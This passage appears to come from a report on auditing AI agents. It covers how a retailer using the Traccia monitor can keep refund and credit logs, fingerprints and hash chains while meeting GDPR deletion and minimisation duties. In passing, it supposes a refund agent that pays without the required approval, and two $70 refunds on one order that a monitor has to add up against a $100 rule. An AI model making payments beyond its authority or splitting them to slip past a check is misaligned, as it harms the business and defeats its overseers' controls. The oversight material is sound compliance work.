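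The fingerprints raise another difficulty because Traccia removes some personal data before exporting the traces. If Traccia calculates a fingerprint from the original text, an auditor can't check it against the redacted copy. If it uses the redacted text, the fingerprint can't show what the original contained. A buyer should ask which version the fingerprint covers and whether anyone keeps the other version.

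Traccia keeps reviews and incident reports in a separate database but deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan. A company on a cheap plan could therefore still have a finding after the trace that supports it has been deleted. For a high-risk system, the customer would need either a plan that keeps the logs for at least six months or its own copy of them.

Naik and colleagues acknowledge that legal conformity is outside the software's scope and that the software doesn't replace a compliance process. *Article 14 at runtime* also distinguishes evidence from a verdict. A company should apply this distinction to any product that advertises automatic compliance.

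### Privacy limits what the retailer can keep

Even routine refund messages can contain sensitive information. A customer may explain that she is returning shoes because of an operation, and the agent's reply may repeat this. The trace then contains health data, along with her name, her address and the name of the manager who approved the refund. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, which may include a judge model's comments about them.

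A legal duty to keep logs can justify storing some personal data, and the right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. This helps justify keeping the credit engine's logs, but it helps less with the refund agent's conversations, because the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems doesn't cover them. The retailer needs another legal basis for storing those messages and a more specific purpose than possible future use.

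The retailer can start by removing data that its checks don't use. Checking the $100 rule requires the order number, amount and approval, but not the customer's name or her reason for returning the shoes. If the retailer deletes order numbers, however, the monitor can no longer add up two $70 refunds on the same order. The retailer could instead replace each order number with a code that stays the same across traces.

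Automatic redaction is less reliable for free text. Traccia looks for fixed patterns, which work well for email addresses and card numbers but won't reliably find a sentence about an operation. A language model might recognise such a sentence, but it would have to read the private text first, possibly on another company's servers.

Deletion also conflicts with hash chains. If a record in the chain includes a customer's message and the retailer deletes the message, an auditor can no longer recalculate that record's fingerprint. One solution is to store the message separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The retailer can then delete the message without breaking the chain.

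A fingerprint can still reveal personal data if the original is easy to guess. There are only 100,000 possible five-digit order numbers, and an ordinary laptop can calculate all their fingerprints in less than a second. For identifiers that the monitor only has to compare, Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which adds a secret key to the calculation. They would keep the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Nobody, including an auditor, can test guesses without the hash key, so the retailer has to decide who holds it.

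Agents with a long-term memory make deletion harder still. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping a conversation for as long as the agent keeps a memory based on it, so that investigators can trace the memory to its source. If the refund agent stores a memory that a customer prefers store credit, the retailer could end up keeping the original conversation for years. When she asks the retailer to delete her data, it has to find both the memory and the conversation.

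The retailer could set different limits for different records. The periods below are illustrative, and local law may require others.

| Record | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amount, order code and approval reference | The monitor, finance staff and auditors | With the accounting records |
| Messages between customers and the agent | Reviewers working on a particular case | After 30 days, unless a case is open |
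| Credit application, score, model version and decision | The credit-risk team and auditors | Once the outcome is known and every legal retention period has passed |
| Fingerprints | Auditors | With the last record they protect |

If a dispute seems likely to go to court, the retailer usually has to suspend deletion of the relevant records.

Short retention limits reduce the harm if someone steals the messages, but they also hinder later investigations. If the retailer took 54 days to discover an improper refund, as OpenAI did with the Medicare access, it would still have the amount and the missing approval on record. But the conversation that might explain why the agent paid would have been deleted more than three weeks earlier.
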